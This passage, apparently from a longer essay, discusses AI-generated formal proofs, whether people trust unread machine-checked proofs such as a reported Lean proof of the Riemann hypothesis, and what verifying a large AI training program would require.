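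*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports a total that comes to nearly 1.5 million lines per library, about seven times the whole seL4 proof. Comparing the costs needs some care, however, because the seL4 team proved that its code does everything an abstract specification requires, which is much more than proving that it doesn't crash. A library could pass Anthropic's test even if it decompressed every file into the same wrong image.

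The new proofs are stronger in a different respect because they are about the compiled program. The compiler is therefore not part of the trusted base, and a compiler bug of the kind Csmith finds can't undermine them. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for verifying compiled programs on x86, the chip family that many servers use.

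AI has also sped up the search for bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had a Claude model formalise one of the company's own software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this a real success but note that it doesn't show the code is correct, since a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. In their experience, writing the model and specification is now the bottleneck. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, makes a similar point about start-ups that want to verify the world's software. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, co-founded one of them, &Truth.

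### Do unread proofs convince anyone?

Nobody is going to read 180 million lines of proof, so such a proof is worthless by the standard of 1979. Mathematicians have recently had to decide whether they accept that standard.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. De Millo and colleagues had cited a false proof of the same hypothesis, which reached *Time* magazine in 1945, as a warning. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The communities ran the checkers on an inert copy, in case the original files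 contained malicious code. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges, but a bug in one checker is unlikely to be present in another written in a different language.

So people do trust proofs that no one has read. They now apply the scrutiny that De Millo and colleagues valued to the statement of the theorem and to the checkers, which are small and shared by everybody. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press for *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that a computer is much pickier than a person, but that its approval did not yet amount to understanding the proof. That is a serious loss for mathematicians, though it may not matter to a team that only wants to know whether its code is right.

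The other argument from 1979, about specifications, has held up much better. The Riemann hypothesis has a short statement that mathematicians have agreed on for generations, so people could check that statement in a day. A program has no such statement until somebody writes one, and IronFleet's designers left out a requirement they cared about.

### What a proof about a training program would still need

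As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI's faulty 2019 program ran to the end without crashing, so it may well have satisfied the property that Anthropic proved for the 123 libraries. A proof that a training program carries out its algorithm would have to cover much more.

| | Anthropic and Theorem's proofs | A large training run |
|---|---|---|
| Property | the program exits normally | the program makes the updates that the algorithm prescribes |
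| Size of input | under 64 MB | 14 GB for the weights of a 7-billion-weight model alone, at two bytes each |
| Execution | one thread | thousands of chips that exchange results |
| Hardware model | RISC-V processor | GPUs or similar chips, and the network between them |

The hardest part is specifying the property to prove. Nobody can prove that a reward measures how happy a text is, for instance, but a team can often specify part of what it wants. It could specify that the new version of the code returns the same reward as the old one for every input. That property doesn't require a definition of happiness, and trying to prove it would have exposed the flipped sign.

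Exclusion is an even better candidate for proof, because its specification is a single equation. A proof would only have to show that the reasoning never reaches the code that computes the reward, so it would work even if that code contained a neural network nobody understands. It would cover every input, including rare cases that random checks of episodes can easily miss. But somebody would still have to correctly identify which text counts as reasoning.

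Rounding is a separate difficulty. A proof about compiled code has to describe the chip's rounding exactly, but the theorem about the training algorithm ignores rounding, so the team also has to prove that the rounded updates stay close enough to the exact ones. For a long run with changing curvature, the provable bound on the accumulated error could easily be too large to be useful. It looks more realistic to bound the error of each step separately and use a convergence theorem that allows for errors.

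Splitting the work across chips adds the kind of boundary where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs. TrainVerify's proofs, for example, assume that the libraries that carry data between chips are correct. Removing that assumption would require verifying those libraries against a model of the network that includes delays, failures and restarts. That model would also need testing, because it could contain a wrong assumption, as Chapar's did about duplicate messages.

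Fetzer was right about hardware. Every proof about a program assumes that the chip works as specified. The proof remains valid even if the chip starts to miscalculate, so only measurement can reveal the fault.
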